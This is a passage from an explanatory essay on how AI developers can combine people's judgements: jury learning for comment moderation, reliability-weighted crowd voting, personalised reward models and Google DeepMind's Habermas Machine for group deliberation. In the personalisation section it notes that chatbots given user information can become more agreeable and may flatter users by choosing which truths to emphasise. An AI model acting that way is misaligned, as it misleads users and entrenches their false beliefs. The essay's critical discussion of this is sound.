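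The simulation can represent groups that seldom volunteer, but only as well as the model can predict their views from the few members who did. The paper is a proposal and includes no experiments. It also suggests that, instead of a single winner, a chatbot could give the three answers that together best represent the raters, so that a minority's view doesn't disappear.

### Choosing whose judgement counts

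Many websites use a model to detect toxic comments, and it usually learns the majority view of whoever labelled its training data. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues at Stanford developed an alternative called jury learning, described in Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022). The moderator of a forum for parents might ask for a jury of 12 with six women and eight parents. The system predicts how each individual labeller would judge a new comment, so it doesn't assume that all parents think alike. It then draws 100 juries that fit the description and shows the moderator how their verdicts vary.

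The researchers asked 18 online forum moderators to choose a jury's make-up by gender, race and politics. The moderators chose nearly three times as many non-white jurors as the original pool of labellers contained, and their juries reached a different decision on 14% of comments.

This shows that the choice of people matters, but not that the juries' decisions were better. A moderator could use the same system to exclude everyone who disagrees with him. But he would have to specify that jury, and others could object to it, whereas usually nobody chooses or examines who is in an ordinary pool of labellers.

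Another approach is to give more weight to people who are usually right. Suppose three raters judge which of two answers is correct. One is right 90% of the time, the other two are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote would be right 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to follow the best rater alone.

She can find that rater without knowing any of the correct answers, because the best rater will agree with each of the others on 58% of questions, while the other two will agree with each other on only 52%. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) uses a method that calculates weights from such patterns of agreement. The paper tests it by training simulated robots to walk or run, using crowds of 7, 11 or 15 simulated raters, most with error rates between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote was more accurate than a simple majority in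 about 90% of the crowds, usually by up to 4 percentage points. It helped most when some raters were much better than others.

The same weights can reveal a minority that wants something different. In one test, 110 simulated raters wanted a hopping robot to move forward and 40 wanted it to jump high. The method separated the groups fairly reliably, and when Chhan and colleagues combined each group's choices separately, at most about 1% of the results were wrong. Once the robot could do both things well, the groups stopped disagreeing and the method could no longer tell them apart.

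Agreement is good evidence of reliability only if people make mistakes independently. If the two weaker raters in the example read the same misleading newspaper and always gave the same answers, they would appear the most reliable of the three. The method assumes that most of the crowd is trying to judge the same thing and is more often right than wrong, so it would rate people who share a widespread misconception as experts. It also requires everyone to judge every pair of answers, which chatbot users never do.

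Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2026 proposal for Community Notes that would judge raters by their demonstrated reliability instead of by how often they agree with others. This might protect well-informed dissenters, but someone still has to define reliability for questions whose answers nobody can check. Test questions with known answers, as used in the defences against data poisoning, can measure reliability on facts but are little help with values.

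### A separate model for each person

If people want different things, a developer could stop looking for one answer that suits everyone. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, compares a model trained on pooled ratings to a single shoe size for all humans. Such a model will poorly suit someone whose tastes in formality, level of detail and style all differ from the majority's.

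Gârbacea cites a benchmark on which personalised models did 15% to 30% better than ordinary ones. She also cites evidence that pooled models may make people's opinions more alike. After prolonged use of a language model, people wrote nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a disputed question.

Personalisation makes sense when the developer wants to know how people differ. In the parcel example, each person's distance from the average was an error, and averaging helped by removing it. If people are saying how long they like answers to be, averaging removes the information the chatbot needs to suit each of them.

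One person's ratings may be too few to train a model. Park and colleagues suggest using everyone's ratings to learn which features of an answer matter to people, and each user's ratings only to learn how much those features matter to her. Another option is to cluster similar users and train a reward model for each cluster. This keeps some of the benefit of numbers, but a user with unusual tastes may not fit any cluster.

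The drawback of a personal model is that no other contributors can cancel out its user's mistakes. Someone who believes a vaccine is dangerous and rewards answers that agree would get a chatbot that repeats his belief more fluently. Meta's researchers found that chatbots can become more agreeable when given information about the user, as did Williams and colleagues.

Gârbacea accepts that personalisation could trap people in their present views and expose them to manipulation. She proposes "bounded personalization", in which style, tone and level of detail vary freely while factual accuracy and safety rules stay the same for everyone. Value-laden subjects fall in between and would need safeguards such as letting users see and correct what the model has learnt about them.

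This seems a sensible division for questions that are clearly about taste or clearly about fact. But many political questions mix facts with values, and a model can flatter a user by choosing which true things to emphasise. Someone, presumably the developer, also has to set the limits for everyone. Her claim that personalisation helps minorities without making anyone else worse off therefore depends on how well those limits work.

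### Discussion instead of counting

All these methods use people's opinions as they are, but people sometimes change their minds when they hear one another's reasons. Politically mixed teams of Wikipedia editors have to reach some agreement on a text, and their articles tend to be better. In a 2024 paper in the journal Science, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a language model could help strangers do something similar. They named their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that fair public discussion can lead people to agree.

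About five people each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether Britain should lower the voting age. The system drafted several statements meant to express the group's common ground, and a reward model predicted how each member would rank them. The system then picked a winner from the predicted rankings, using a voting rule whose result doesn't change when near-copies of a statement are added. The members criticised the winning statement in writing, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

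More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants with a financial incentive to do well, not professionals, so a trained mediator might have done better. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points after the process. The revised statements also gave the minority's criticisms more weight than its share of the group, so the system was not simply repeating the majority's view. An online citizens' assembly of about 200 people, chosen to resemble the British population, produced similar results.

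Critics have questioned whether this counts as deliberation, since the participants never spoke to one another. Melanie Garson, who studies conflict resolution at University College London, told the Guardian that the system didn't let people explain their feelings and so develop empathy with those who disagreed. She also worried that some minorities might be too small to influence a group's statement but could still suffer most from the result. A minority that makes up 2% of the population would be absent from about nine in ten random groups of five.

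The system also didn't check facts. If all five members believed the same false claim, the system could help them express it more clearly, and their agreement might make them more confident, as it did with the students in Zurich. Agreement is more useful on questions of value, where the group is looking for a policy its members can accept rather than a fact they have missed.

Deliberation also takes much more of people's time than a thumbs-up, so a developer could use it for only a few questions. It would probably be most useful for writing general principles, like those in Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. Developers would still need ratings, or a model that applies the principles, to judge the millions of answers the principles are meant to cover.
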